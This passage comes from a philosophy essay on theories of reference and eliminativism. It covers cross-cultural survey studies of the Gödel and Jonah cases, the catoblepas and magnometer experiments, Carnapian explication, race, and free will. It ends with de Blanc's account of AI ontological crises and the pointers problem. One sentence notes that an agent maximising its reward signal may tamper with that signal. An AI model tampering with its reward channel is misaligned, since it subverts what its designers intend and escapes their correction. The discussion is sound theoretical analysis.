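| Gödel type: someone else fits the description | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| Jonah type: nobody fits the description | 1.23 | 1.32 |

On the Gödel stories, Western students gave Kripke's answer about 56% of the time and Chinese students about 32%. The two groups did not differ significantly on the Jonah stories, which the researchers thought might have been too long and complicated. They also suggested that students may be reluctant to interpret a speaker as talking about nobody. If that is right, surveys of this kind will underestimate how often people think words fail to refer.

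The philosopher Barry Lam suspected that the Hong Kong students had misunderstood the English. He gave Cantonese speakers a story in Cantonese about people who know Shakespeare only as the author of *Romeo and Juliet*. In the story, someone called Spencer really wrote the play. The Cantonese speakers mostly gave the causal-historical answer. Machery, Deutsch and colleagues replied in *Semantic intuitions* (2010) by translating the original Gödel story into Chinese. Of 71 Hong Kong students, 61% still gave the descriptivist answer, while 62% of 82 Americans who read the story in English gave the causal-historical one. The researchers also gave Lam's story to Hong Kong students in English, and 18 out of 19 said that the people in it were talking about Shakespeare.

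So the story explained the difference, not the language. Machery and colleagues suggest that Lam's wording implies that other people know much more about Shakespeare, and that repeating the name in the question pushes readers towards the man who bears it. Both explanations are reasonable, and they show how easily a writer can change the result without meaning to.

Thirteen studies of this kind have tested 4,691 participants in total. On Gödel stories that closely follow the original, Western participants gave the causal-historical answer 55% of the time and East Asian participants 36%. With all the other stories included, the figures are 58% and 50%. The results vary so much that a new study of Western participants could plausibly find anything from 35% to 77%. The difference may appear early in life. *What is in a name* (2018) asked 40 American and 30 Chinese children of about seven whether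 statements containing names were true, and seems to have found the same difference.

There is good evidence for a modest cultural difference in judgements about one type of story. The disagreement within each culture matters more for eliminativism, because Churchland and Lycan grew up speaking the same language and still disagree about whether beliefs exist.

### What disagreement does to arguments from reference

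Mallon and colleagues, the same four philosophers, accept this variation and ask whether anyone could still use a theory of reference to show that beliefs do or do not exist. They grant that the step from "does not refer" to "does not exist" can be justified, but argue that there is an earlier problem with the theory of reference itself. They consider three responses to this problem.

One option is to give up looking for a substantive theory of reference. This rules out arguments from reference, because their first premise is such a theory.

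Another option is to rely less on judgements about cases and choose a theory for its consequences. A philosopher who thinks that science discovers real things might adopt the causal-historical theory because it implies that Bohr referred to electrons. But she can't then use the theory to argue for that view, since the view was her reason for adopting it. Mallon and colleagues say they have no idea what other independent evidence there could be. Jackson's view about the job of language and Lewis's about natural referents are attempts to supply some. This option is therefore less hopeless than Mallon and colleagues suggest, although neither proposal settles what "belief" refers to.

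They mostly discuss referential pluralism, the view that words refer in different ways for people with different judgements. They call people who share the same judgements about a set of cases an "intuition group". Suppose Group A has descriptivist judgements about "belief", Group B has causal-historical ones, and nothing fits the folk description of beliefs. Then "Beliefs do not exist" is true when said by someone in Group A, and "Beliefs do exist" is true when said by someone in Group B. The two speakers don't contradict each other, just as someone in New York who says "It's noon" doesn't contradict someone in Paris who says "It's not noon".

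Mallon and colleagues think it is even more absurd that nobody knows which group they belong to. People from the same city and university can have different judgements, so we would have to test each person separately, and on many cases, because each theory has many versions that differ over details such as how closely a thing must fit a description. We also can't rely on the theory that someone defends. Before Kripke, almost every philosopher held a description theory, yet many of them would probably have agreed with him about Gödel if they had been told the story in 1931. So if pluralism is true, we cannot tell whether two people who seem to be arguing about beliefs, or about any other subject, disagree or are talking past each other.

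They also object that judgements about Gödel differ between people who seem to speak the same dialect. When people disagree about whether a sentence is grammatical, they usually speak different languages or dialects, which is partly why linguists trust those judgements. The contrast suggests that judgements about Gödel may not be good evidence about reference at all.

The claim that we never know whether we disagree about anything is too strong. *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma* (Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson, 2010) replies that two ways of fixing reference can pick out the same thing, as both kinds of theory do for "water" and "Venus", so people in different groups can talk about the weather without difficulty. *If Folk Intuitions Vary, Then What?* (Machery, Mallon and colleagues, 2013) accepts this but answers that philosophical arguments tend to concern the very words on which the theories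 differ. That seems right about "belief". Limiting the problem to such words makes the paper's conclusion less shocking, because it is easier to accept that two philosophers may be talking past each other about beliefs than that everyone may be doing so about everything.

Andow argues in *Intuitions, Disagreement and Referential Pluralism* that members of different groups could still disagree even if pluralism were true. When one person says that ginger beer is tasty and another denies it, they seem to assert and deny the same thing. According to some philosophers, whether that claim is true depends on who assesses it, not on who said it. A pluralist could say the same about "Beliefs exist". The sentence would have the same meaning for everyone, but it would be false as assessed by Group A and true as assessed by Group B. Nobody in either group could then consistently count both the person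 who asserts it and the person who denies it as right.

This preserves the disagreement but not the argument from reference, because a member of Group A who concludes that beliefs do not exist has no argument that should persuade a member of Group B. Andow also mentions ways to avoid pluralism, such as looking for the one theory that fits as many of everyone's judgements as possible, or explaining some judgements as mistakes.

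### Whose judgements, and about what?

The most direct objection to these findings is that the Gödel story is not a good test. Ichikawa and colleagues point out that a description theorist can give Kripke's answer if she thinks the description is something like "the person from whom this name comes". The question is also ambiguous. If you see Jones in the distance, mistake him for Smith and say "Smith is raking the leaves", you are in a sense talking about Jones, although "Smith" still refers to Smith. Students who say that John is talking about Schmidt may only mean that John has the discoverer in mind. Readers may also be unsure whether to answer from John's point of view or from that of the narrator, who knows about the theft. In the few studies that clearly asked for the narrator's point of view, a larger share of participants from both cultures gave the causal-historical answer.

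One suggested test is whether speakers withdraw a statement when they learn more. Suppose a woman thinks Aristotle wrote *The Republic* and says of a passage in it, "Aristotle makes a logical mistake here." Then she learns that Plato wrote the book. If she used "Aristotle" to mean just "the author of *The Republic*", she could insist her statement was literally true. If the causal-historical theory is correct, she should withdraw it.

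Ichikawa and colleagues also think the Gödel story was never very important to Kripke's case. His main argument was that people can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman when all they know about him is that he is a famous physicist, which is true of many other people. Kripke allowed that a few names, such as "Jack the Ripper", get their reference from a description. On their reading, the Gödel story shows only that such names are very rare rather than just rare.

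Machery and colleagues answer that they were criticising the practice of using judgements about cases to find the correct theory, not trying to refute Kripke. Even if the case of "Feynman" refutes the simple description theory, many causal-historical theories remain, and they differ about how people introduce a word and what happens when its use drifts. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland and now refers to an island, so an unbroken chain of speakers cannot by itself determine what a word refers to. To choose among the remaining theories, philosophers would need judgements about more elaborate cases, and people probably disagree about those too. This reply is strong for "belief", because knowing that "Feynman" refers to Feynman does not tell us whether a word introduced by a largely false theory refers to anything.

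Devitt accepts that ordinary people's judgements are unreliable, but thinks experts' judgements are better because experts know more about language. Machery and colleagues reply that training improves judgement in some fields, such as weather forecasting, but not in others, such as lie detection with a polygraph. Nobody has shown which group the philosophy of language belongs to. On the Gödel question, linguists who study the history or social use of languages are more inclined to side with the description theory than semanticists and philosophers of language, who are likely to have read Kripke.

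Devitt would rather do without such judgements and look at how people use words. The philosopher Genoveva Martí similarly objects that researchers who run these surveys ask people to theorise about reference when they could observe people referring. Her objection fits Kripke and Putnam's approach. Martí explains in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms* that, on this approach, facts unknown to a competent speaker can help to determine what her words refer to. A speaker might therefore use a name just as the causal-historical theory predicts and still describe her own use wrongly when asked.

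Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, carried out this proposal by getting people to produce statements containing the names. They found that the results counted "decisively" against the classical description theories. They also asked people whether statements such as "Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a thief and a liar" were true. Between 81% and 96% gave the answer the causal-historical theory predicts, depending on the story and the statement. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) takes the same approach to words for kinds of living things.

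### Magnometers

Those percentages seem to clearly favour the causal-historical theory. Toorman and Haukioja, in *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, tested the method by replacing the names in these stories with general terms for tools and games. In one story, all that students in Hong Kong ever learn about an instrument called a "magnometer" is that it measures magnetic fields. In fact, the instruments measure the spectrum of light and cannot measure magnetic fields, but nobody has noticed.

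Hardly any philosopher would defend a causal-historical theory of words for tools and games, because what makes something a tool of a certain kind is mainly what it is for. If the stories measure what they are meant to measure, people should rarely give causal-historical answers about tools and games. More than a thousand British participants each read one story, either an original about a person or a version about a tool or game. The originals were the Gödel story, a similar one about a dog race from the study of children, and two from Devitt and Porot, about Tsu Ch'ung Chih and Ambiorix. The Ambiorix story followed the Jonah pattern. Both of the Devitt and Porot stories had a version A, in which the causal-historical answer was "false", and a version B, in which it was "true".

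| Original story | Causal-historical answers: names | Tools | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 74% | 49% | 31% |
| Dog race | 75% | 61% | 71% |
| Tsu Ch'ung Chih, version A | 95% | 67% | 61% |
| Tsu Ch'ung Chih, version B | 84% | 69% | 83% |
| Ambiorix, version A | 71% | 82% | 76% |
| Ambiorix, version B | 86% | 96% | 79% |

In ten of the twelve comparisons, most people gave the supposedly causal-historical answer about a tool or a game. To check that participants did not hold a causal-historical theory of such words, Toorman and Haukioja described new devices and games that did the same job in a different way. For four of the five words they tested, between 78% and 98% of participants counted the new thing as one of the old kind. For "magnometer" the figure was 60%, which is too close to an even split to show much. Toorman and Haukioja conclude that the stories do not show whether people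 follow the causal-historical theory. Participants may just be repeating what the narrator has told them.

These results support the Gödel question more than the others. People were much more likely to give the causal-historical answer about Gödel than about a tool or a game, so the question may measure something about names after all. The results support the Jonah pattern least. In those stories, nothing is supposed to fit the word, and people gave causal-historical answers about as often whether or not the word was a name.

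The magnometer story also resembles the problem of elimination, because everything people believe about magnometers is false. A strict description theorist would conclude that there are no magnometers. Of the 42 people who read one version, 69% instead agreed that magnometers can measure the spectrum of light, which amounts to retaining the concept. But the narrator had already said that "these instruments" exist and do something else. The narrator could instead have said that there are no instruments of the kind the students learned about, only some devices that measure light. The facts would be the same, but readers would probably be much less inclined to say that magnometers exist.

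Any survey about elimination is hard to word without suggesting an answer. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people would keep the word "belief" if Clouseau's memory worked like Network A. If she writes that psychologists have discovered that beliefs are not separate states, her wording already implies that beliefs exist. If she writes instead that psychologists have found no separate states of the kind people call beliefs, her wording comes close to implying that there are no beliefs.

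### An animal nobody could look in the eye

Words for natural kinds are more like "phlogiston" and "belief" than names or words for tools are. In an experiment in *Ambiguous Reference*, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon used the word "catoblepas". Medieval writers described the catoblepas as a bull-like animal with a head so heavy that it always hung down and a gaze that killed anyone who met it. Nothing fits this description, but the reports came from encounters with wildebeest. Participants tended to reject "Catoblepas exist" and accept "Catoblepas are wildebeest".

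Since there are plenty of wildebeest, both answers can be right only if the word "catoblepas" shifts its reference, and the three philosophers conclude that it does. On their account, people read the word descriptively when they consider whether catoblepas exist, so it refers to nothing, but causal-historically when they consider what catoblepas are, so it refers to wildebeest. If "belief" works the same way, then "There are no beliefs" and "Beliefs are really patterns in a network" might both be true in the conversations where people would naturally say them.

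A simpler explanation is that "Catoblepas are wildebeest" can be a short way of saying that wildebeest gave rise to the reports, in which case the word need not have two references. Similarly, someone who hears moaning in the chimney and says "The ghost is just the wind" is explaining what people have mistaken for a ghost, and does not think that any ghosts exist. Critics have also objected that the familiar arguments against description theories apply equally to a theory on which a word sometimes refers by description. Kripke suggested testing for real ambiguity by looking for languages that use two separate words. "Bank" passes this test because many languages have different words for the financial institution and the side of a river. It would be much more surprising to find a language with two words for catoblepas, one for each supposed reference.

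On either explanation, the first answer is the important one for eliminativism. The participants knew what real thing had caused the reports, but they still tended to say that catoblepas do not exist. People usually say the same about phlogiston, and this verdict is hard to explain on Lycan's theory.

It also differs from the verdict on Attila, where most students thought the speaker was talking about the real nobleman. People may treat names and kinds differently. But the questions also differed, since the students had to say whom a speaker was talking about, not whether Attila existed. Bishop's Gremlin example shows that these questions can have different answers, since a man can be talking about light even though there are no Gremlins. If people generally answer the two questions differently, even careful surveys about what speakers are talking about will provide little evidence about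 elimination.

### Two ways of being water

Several other studies are about what makes something a member of a kind. Most philosophers have said that the water-like liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth is not water. Tobia, Newman and Knobe found that people use two sets of criteria. One concerns a thing's deeper causal properties, and the liquid can meet the other without having those properties, so people do not simply agree with the philosophers. *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference* (2012) extended the work on names to concepts of kinds, and found that the same person may rely on causal facts in one case and on descriptions in another.

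*Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) tested whether natural kind terms have two extensions by giving 600 people stories about newly discovered samples, such as a water-like substance that is not H2O, with three different sets of questions. Toorman and Haukioja cite this study as evidence that people classify natural kinds and artefacts in systematically different ways. This makes its method more promising than the Gödel and Jonah stories, which often produce similar answers whether the word is a name or a term for a tool or game.

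If people use two sets of criteria for "belief", they might say that Clouseau has beliefs in one sense, because his states guide what he says and does, but not in another, because those states lack the right inner structure. That would resemble Stich's 1992 view that eliminativism is true on some accounts of reference and false on others. It would not support his 1991 view that the question has no answer because people's judgements do not settle it.

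### The data Stich lacked

In 1991 Stich had too little data to show that people often have no clear judgement about what the terms of badly mistaken theories refer to. His later pilot study found disagreement, and Machery and colleagues mention unpublished results in which judgements about natural kind terms varied even more than judgements about names. But people can disagree when each of them has a clear judgement, so neither result is evidence that people have none.

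The later surveys are not much better suited to the purpose. Most of them offer only two answers, so a person with no opinion has to pick one. Of the people who read the tool version of the Gödel story, 49% gave the causal-historical answer, which could mean that about half were confident of each answer or that everyone was guessing. The catoblepas experiment counts a little against Stich, because people leaned towards a definite verdict about a description that was entirely wrong. But one experiment about a legendary animal is weak evidence about scientific theories, and none of these surveys asked about beliefs.

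A better experiment would follow Stich's own test with "virus". Different groups would read about the same theory with one, three or all of its main claims false, in wording that neither keeps nor drops the disputed term. They could answer that nothing settles whether the things exist. They would answer again some weeks later, so that researchers could tell a settled judgement from a guess. Until someone does this, Stich's premise has little more support than it had in 1991.

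## Keeping or dropping a word as a decision

If nothing settles whether "belief" refers to the states in Clouseau's head, people will have to decide what to say about him. They can decide whether to keep using the word and whether to define it more exactly, but it doesn't follow that they can decide whether beliefs exist.

Dropping the word "hysteria" was a decision about how to classify patients. In the late nineteenth century, hysteria was one of psychiatry's most prominent diagnoses. Jean-Martin Charcot, who led research on it in Paris, thought that a brain disturbance caused it, and kept adding varieties such as hysterical fever and hysterical tic. Later psychiatrists lost interest. The third edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual dropped the word and divided its cases among other diagnoses, such as conversion disorder. But Ludwig (2013), in *Hysteria, race,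 and phlogiston*, finds little reason to think that the behaviour disappeared with the word, since many of the symptoms turn up under the newer names.

Astronomers settled the definition of "planet" by a decision. Until 2006 they had nine agreed examples but no agreed definition. The International Astronomical Union then decided, roughly, that a planet must orbit a star, be big enough for gravity to have made it round, and have cleared its orbit of debris. Pluto fails the last condition. The astronomers could have left that condition out, and Pluto would still count as a planet, along with several other small bodies. Pluto's size, its orbit and the debris around it would have been the same either way. Once the astronomers had adopted the condition, though, they could not decide whether Pluto met it.

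James Cook charted Sandy Island in the Pacific in 1774, and it stayed on maps for more than two hundred years, until an expedition in 2012 confirmed that it wasn't there. Cartographers could have kept the name by giving it to another island, but neither keeping nor dropping it would have put land where Cook had drawn it. Ludwig thinks that most eliminations in the human sciences fall between correcting a factual mistake like this one and making a conceptual choice.

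Psychologists could likewise stop using the word "belief", or define a belief as a separate inner state. Neither choice would affect whether Clouseau has a separate state for the information that the hotel is closed.

### The dispute about race

Philosophers disagree about whether races exist, although they agree about most of the relevant facts. Mallon (2006), in *‘Race’*, starts from a view that nearly all scholars of the subject now reject, which he calls racialism. It holds that humanity divides into a few groups, each of whose members share inherited physical, moral and intellectual characteristics that people outside the group lack. Studies of human genes have found at least as much variation within the groups people call races as between them. Philosophers who accept this draw three different conclusions:

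- **Sceptics**, such as Anthony Appiah and Naomi Zack, conclude that there are no races. They think racialism is part of what people ordinarily mean by "race", so on a description theory the word refers to nothing.
- **Constructionists** think that races exist because people classify one another by race. Michael Root, for example, holds that a person belongs to a race only in places where people use that race to divide people, so there were no races in ancient Athens. Some constructionists also use a description theory, but they leave racialism out of the description.
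- **Population naturalists**, such as Robin Andreasen and Kitcher, think that races are, or once were, populations whose members had children mostly with one another. Andreasen defends this departure from the ordinary view by pointing to the causal theory of reference.

Appiah doubts that a causal theory would help. If "race" refers to populations that rarely intermarry with others, the Amish might be a race, but the large groups that Americans call races would not be.

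Mallon argues that the three camps disagree about very little except the word. All of them can accept that racialism is false, that people classify one another by skin colour and ancestry, that this has done great harm, and that human populations were once more isolated than they are now. They can also agree about policy while describing it differently. Where a constructionist might say that black Americans of the twentieth century are owed redress, a sceptic can say that redress is owed to the people whom others classified as black.

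A correct theory of reference would not settle how people should talk either. Someone could think that racial terms refer to nothing but are useful enough to keep, or that they do refer to something but that using them risks making oppression look legitimate. According to Mallon, people should decide by weighing such things as the value of racial terms in research, their part in promoting or fighting racism, the communities people have formed around them, and their use in correcting past injustice. The answer may also differ between fields. Appiah is fairly comfortable with the word "race" in some parts of population genetics but would like it to matter less to people's social identities. The philosopher Sally Haslanger similarly asks what we should mean by racial terms as well as what we do mean.

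How people talk can also change what exists. Kitcher points out that if Americans use racial categories when they choose whom to marry, using these categories could produce populations that are biologically distinct to some degree. But this happens through marriages and births over generations. Nobody can create such a population just by adopting a definition that it would satisfy.

Mallon's argument is convincing about race because the philosophers he discusses do not seriously dispute the facts he lists. It applies less well to beliefs. Churchland and his critics disagree about how the mind works as well as about what to call its states, and deciding how to talk would not settle how the mind works. Practical reasons for using a word, like those for teaching phlogiston in a chemistry class, are not evidence that it refers to anything.

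### Explication

Pinder (2017), in *The Explication Defence of Arguments from Reference*, holds that there are also good reasons for adopting a definition, and that they can be used to defend arguments like Churchland's. Mallon and colleagues had objected that nobody can justify the theory of reference such an argument relies on, because people's judgements about reference vary. Pinder replies that a theorist can introduce a new concept and stipulate how its reference is fixed, in which case other people's judgements about the Gödel story make no difference.

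The method comes from Carnap, who called it explication. A theorist takes a vague everyday concept and replaces it, for some theoretical purpose, with a more exact one. The new concept doesn't have to match the old one's extension, so explications are not true or false, but they can be good or bad. Carnap gave four tests:

1. The new concept should resemble the old one in the ways that matter.
2. It should be precise.
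3. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that it helps to state many general truths.
4. It should be simple, as far as the other three tests allow.

The new definition of "planet" does well on these tests. It keeps eight of the nine old examples and excludes things that nobody called planets, such as the Moon. It will probably be more useful to astronomers than a list. It is not perfectly precise, because it doesn't specify exactly how clear an orbit must be. Pinder thinks this is good, because astronomers don't yet know enough to choose a good cutoff.

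Pinder then adds a rule that when people theorise about a subject, they ought to use the good new concept in place of the old one, and may express it with the old word. This rule is meant to distinguish explication from mere stipulation. If Churchland had simply announced that he would use "belief" for whatever comes close enough to satisfying the laws of folk psychology, nobody else would have had a reason to follow him, and critics could have accused him of presenting a claim about those laws as a claim about beliefs. If the new concept is a good explication, other theorists do have a reason to adopt it.

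Andreasen's new concept of a race is a branch of the family tree of human populations, made up of one population and all its descendant populations. Mallon and colleagues had said her argument assumes a causal theory of reference. On Pinder's reading, it uses a description theory, because a race is whatever fits this definition. The causal theory only seemed necessary because she keeps using the word "race" for something ordinary people do not have in mind. Pinder thinks the definition is precise and likely to help biologists state generalisations about how genes are distributed. It also keeps two parts of the ordinary idea, that races are natural subdivisions of the species and that their members share ancestry.

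The resemblance is weaker than this suggests. Andreasen uses a tree from genetic research published in 1991, in which the populations of Southeast Asia and the Pacific split from the other non-African populations before northeast Asians split from Europeans. Any branch that contains both northeast and southeast Asians therefore also contains Europeans, so "Asian" does not name a race on her definition. Whether that is too large a departure depends on what the concept is for. A geneticist may not mind, but a lawyer dealing with discrimination against Asian Americans could not use her definition.

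Even if we adopted the definition, biologists would still have to find out whether there are any races today. Andreasen believes that such branches once existed but that migration and intermarriage have been dissolving them, and she leaves open whether any remain.

### Does a new definition answer the old question?

For beliefs, the laws of folk psychology would define the new concepts. Pinder argues that these concepts resemble the ordinary ones because they support the same kind of explanation, such as that Anna went to the peephole because she thought someone was at the door. Spelling out the laws makes the new concepts precise. If Churchland is right that the laws are radically false, nothing falls under the new concepts, and he can say that there are no beliefs.

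The difficulty is the test of fruitfulness. Pinder says that the concepts pass because they figure in many general laws, but Churchland thinks those laws are false. Pinder answers that physicists regard the concept of a string as fruitful although string theory may be wrong. This reply is fair while the truth of a theory is undecided, but less persuasive once people have concluded that the theory is false, which is when an eliminativist needs it. Astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that eight known bodies satisfy. It is hard to see why psychologists would adopt a definition of "belief" that they expected nothing to satisfy, unless they wanted to state that there are no beliefs.

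Critics might prefer a rival definition, for example that a belief is any state that carries information and guides action. Pinder replies that they have to show that the rival does better on Carnap's tests, and that Churchland would expect it to fail one of them. If the rival concept appears in good explanations of behaviour, those explanations must be very unlike everyday ones, because otherwise the everyday concepts would not have been empty. If it doesn't appear in such explanations, it is not fruitful.

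This reply works only if folk psychology is wrong about nearly everything. If Clouseau's memory works like Network A, folk psychology is wrong about separateness but right that he has information about the hotel and acts on it. Many everyday explanations would survive with little change, and psychologists could go on using them under the rival definition. People who disagreed about how much weight to give separateness in the old definition will now disagree about whether a concept without it is similar enough to the old one. But explication does improve the debate in one respect, because psychologists can try both concepts and see which helps them explain more.

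Explication also avoids Bishop and Stich's objection that nobody has shown that a substantive theory of reference satisfies the disquotation principle. If a theorist stipulates that "belief" now means whatever comes close enough to satisfying certain laws, then in this new sense something is a belief if and only if it comes close enough, and nobody needs to defend that claim.

However, the conclusion is only about beliefs in the new sense. When Anna's friends said that she believed someone was at the door, they were not using a concept that a theorist later introduced for psychology. With a good explication, psychologists know what to say from now on, and this may be all that some eliminativists want. But the explication does not show whether what Anna's friends said was true. Astronomers who now deny that Pluto is a planet need not conclude that everyone who called it one in 1990 was mistaken.

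### Free will

*Free will eliminativism* (Caruso 2015) describes a proposal about free will that gives practical reasons a different role. The proposal comes from Shaun Nichols, who worked with Stich on the surveys about Gödel. When researchers describe a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens, most people say that nobody in it has free will. So the ordinary idea of free will seems to require choices that earlier events do not determine. Nichols assumes for the sake of argument that there are no such choices, and asks whether free will doesn't exist or people were just wrong about what it is like. There are precedents for both answers, since people kept the word "whale" when they learned that whales are not fish, but came to deny that there were any witches.

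Nichols believes, as *Ambiguous Reference* argues, that words like these shift between a descriptive and a causal-historical reading. So "Free will does not exist" can be true in one conversation and "Free will isn't what we thought it was" in another. According to the publisher's description of his book *Bound*, Nichols takes a pragmatic approach to what we should do about this, and the practical considerations vary with context. One can imagine that a judge tempted to make a criminal suffer for the sake of it should remember that nobody has the free will people once believed in, while someone trying to quit smoking might do better to remember that people make real choices.

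If Nichols is right about reference, people can decide for practical reasons whether to keep or drop a word without making anything false come true, because they are only choosing between two true sentences. This requires both sentences to be true. In *Why we should(n’t) be discretionists about free will*, Kelly McCormick doubts that Nichols can consistently hold both that each side speaks truly and that their different practical interests explain away the apparent disagreement. In *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will*, she argues that the concerns behind each way of fixing reference favour keeping free will.

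Caruso argues for the opposite conclusion. He accepts for the sake of argument that reference is ambiguous, but thinks free will does not exist on either reading. On the descriptive reading, nothing fits the description. On the causal-historical reading, the answer depends on what people first attached the words to, and Caruso thinks this was largely the experience of acting freely. People with anarchic hand syndrome feel that one of their hands acts on its own. Caruso thinks that if everyone had always felt like that about everything they did, nobody would have come up with the idea of free will, even if people had still been able to act for reasons. He adds that the experience of acting freely is an experience of making undetermined choices, and that it is probably mistaken.

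Caruso may well be right about where the idea came from, but to reach his conclusion he also has to show that "free will" refers to what the experience of acting freely seems to reveal and not to the cause of that experience. People can introduce a word through a misleading experience and still refer to whatever causes it. The stars look like small lights on the inside of a dome, and people who named them on that basis were still naming stars. If an ordinary ability to weigh reasons and make decisions causes the experience of acting freely, "free will" could refer to that ability. Determining which of the two "free will" refers to is the same kind of problem that the causal-historical theory had with "phlogiston", and practical reasons can't solve it.

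### Good reasons and bad ones

Stich's *Deconstructing the Mind* gives social influences more weight. According to the publisher's description at Powell's, Stich holds that disputes such as the one over whether beliefs exist will be resolved by a pragmatic process rather than by science, and that social and political considerations will play a major role in that process.

This plausibly predicts what people will end up saying, but it doesn't explain what makes them right. Ludwig gives the example of the Soviet Union, where much of genetics disappeared from science in the wake of Lysenkoism, the official campaign against it. The campaign limited what Soviet biologists could say for a time, but it did not stop "gene" from referring, and it gave them no reason to think that genes were unreal.

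Some choices about words are better than others, depending on the reasons for them. A choice is arbitrary if nothing favours one option over another. Field's isolated mathematicians, who have two symbols for the square roots of −1, would be choosing arbitrarily if they decided which of the two to translate as "i". Astronomers, however, had reasons to prefer some definitions of "planet" over others. Defining a planet as any of the nine bodies on the old list would not have been false, but it would have been a bad choice because it would have left them with no principled way to classify the next body they found.

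Good reasons may still leave more than one option open. Pinder recognises that a vague concept can have several good replacements, but does not decide whether a theorist may use any of them or must use the best. People with different purposes can also choose differently without being mistaken, as a geneticist and a civil-rights lawyer might with "race". What counts as a good choice then depends on the purpose, but it is not a matter of taste once the purpose is fixed.

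A definition can also serve its purpose well without helping with a question or commitment that people expressed in the old words. Suppose a man promises his wife to give up drinking, and then decides that "drinking" should mean drinking spirits. He may have a good reason, such as that the narrower category is more useful in his research on liver disease. If he then has a beer with dinner, he has still broken his promise, because what he promised depends on what the two of them meant by "drinking" when he made it. If they had never settled whether alcohol-free beer counted, his research would not settle it either. He would have to think about why she wanted the promise, or ask her.

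## Whether an AI's ontological crisis has a factual answer

If an artificial agent replaces the world model in which its designers stated its goal, it faces the question of what the goal covers in the new model. A man who has promised to give up drinking faces a similar question about alcohol-free beer, and he can ask his wife whether she meant to include it. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc calls the agent's situation an ontological crisis and proposes a way to resolve it.

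De Blanc assumes that the goal is a utility function, which gives a number to every state that the agent's world model allows, with higher numbers for better states. For each action, the agent multiplies the number for each possible result by that result's probability and adds up the products. It then picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a room at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on how atoms move, so its utility function is in effect about their movement. Atoms are not basic or clearly defined objects in a quantum model, which may not mention them at all. If the agent adopts such a model, its utility function no longer applies, and it can't compare actions until it has a new one.

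Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings, which keep the same form when the model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, for example, always tries to maximise the values on its reward channel. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because designers usually want changes in the world, and an agent that only maximises a signal may tamper with it.

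### Translating the old goal

De Blanc's idea is to match the states of the new model with states of the old one and let them inherit the old numbers. If U is the old utility function and φ is a map from the new model to the old, the new utility function is U ∘ φ, which means "apply φ, then U". The match may be uncertain, so φ gives each new state w a probability of corresponding to each old state v. The utility of w is then an average:

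U₁(w) = Σ φ(v | w) × U(v)

with the sum taken over all the old states.

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc considers only models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving between states. Another matrix, S, holds the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

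A good φ should let either model stand in for the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, one should be able to translate the present state into the old model, work out the result there and translate it back. This requires a second map, ψ, from the old model to the new. De Blanc chooses φ and ψ together to make the following total as small as possible:

Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(S₁ ‖ S₀φ) + D(S₀ ‖ S₁ψ)

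The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is zero when they match. (The last two terms follow the paper's verbal description, because the matrix sizes in its printed formula do not fit together.)

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. A simple search program, started ten times from random values, found several imperfect solutions. The best one gave the matches below. The last row adds a different goal, standing in the left half of the corridor.

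| Square in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching square in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about half each | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal is the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal is the left half | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. It is less clear what the left-half goal requires, because the old model had no middle square. The procedure gives that square a utility of one half, which is a reasonable compromise, but nobody would say the agent has discovered what "the left half" meant all along.

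De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also doesn't cover continuous models or agents whose sensors or motors change. In an online discussion of the paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought any search for an algorithm was premature while so many philosophical problems remained. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is asymmetric. For example, approximating a fair coin by one that lands heads 90% of the time gives a divergence of 0.51, whereas approximating the biased coin by the fair one gives 0.37. A different measure might select a different φ, and the paper gives no reason to think that the Kullback-Leibler divergence finds what the goal was really about.

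Sometimes two matches tie on this measure even though they give the agent different goals. Suppose a coin lies in a sealed box, and the agent, which wants it to show heads, can turn it over but never see it. Matching heads with heads and matching heads with tails predict every sensor reading equally well, so both get a perfect score, but the second match would leave the agent wanting tails. The total that de Blanc minimises depends only on predictions, and people can care about differences that don't affect what they will observe.

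### When the new model has no ancestors in it

*The Pointers Problem*, an online essay, makes this last point about human values. An AI might show someone pictures of two possible worlds and ask which is better. If one world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, the person may rank the worlds equally, although she would much prefer the one without the genocide. People value things in their world models, and many of those things are latent variables, which explain observations but are not directly observed. The AI may have a better model with no counterpart for some of them.

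Readers of the essay discussed people who justify nearly everything they value as a way of making their ancestors happy, and who believe that the ancestors are still around to be happy or sad. If these people learn that there are no such spirits, they could respond in at least four ways:

- give up whatever they valued for the ancestors' sake and keep the rest;
- value all the same things for other reasons;
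- value the same things under a more abstract idea of making one's ancestors happy, which doesn't require the ancestors to be around;
- keep most of their values, but change those that the belief had distorted.

An AI meant to pursue these people's goals would act differently depending on which response it assumed. De Blanc's procedure would not help it much. If the old model explained good harvests by the ancestors' good moods, the best match for a good mood might be a certain pattern of rainfall, and the AI would try to make it rain. Papineau had a similar complaint about the causal-historical theory, on which "spirit possession" refers to psychological disturbance.

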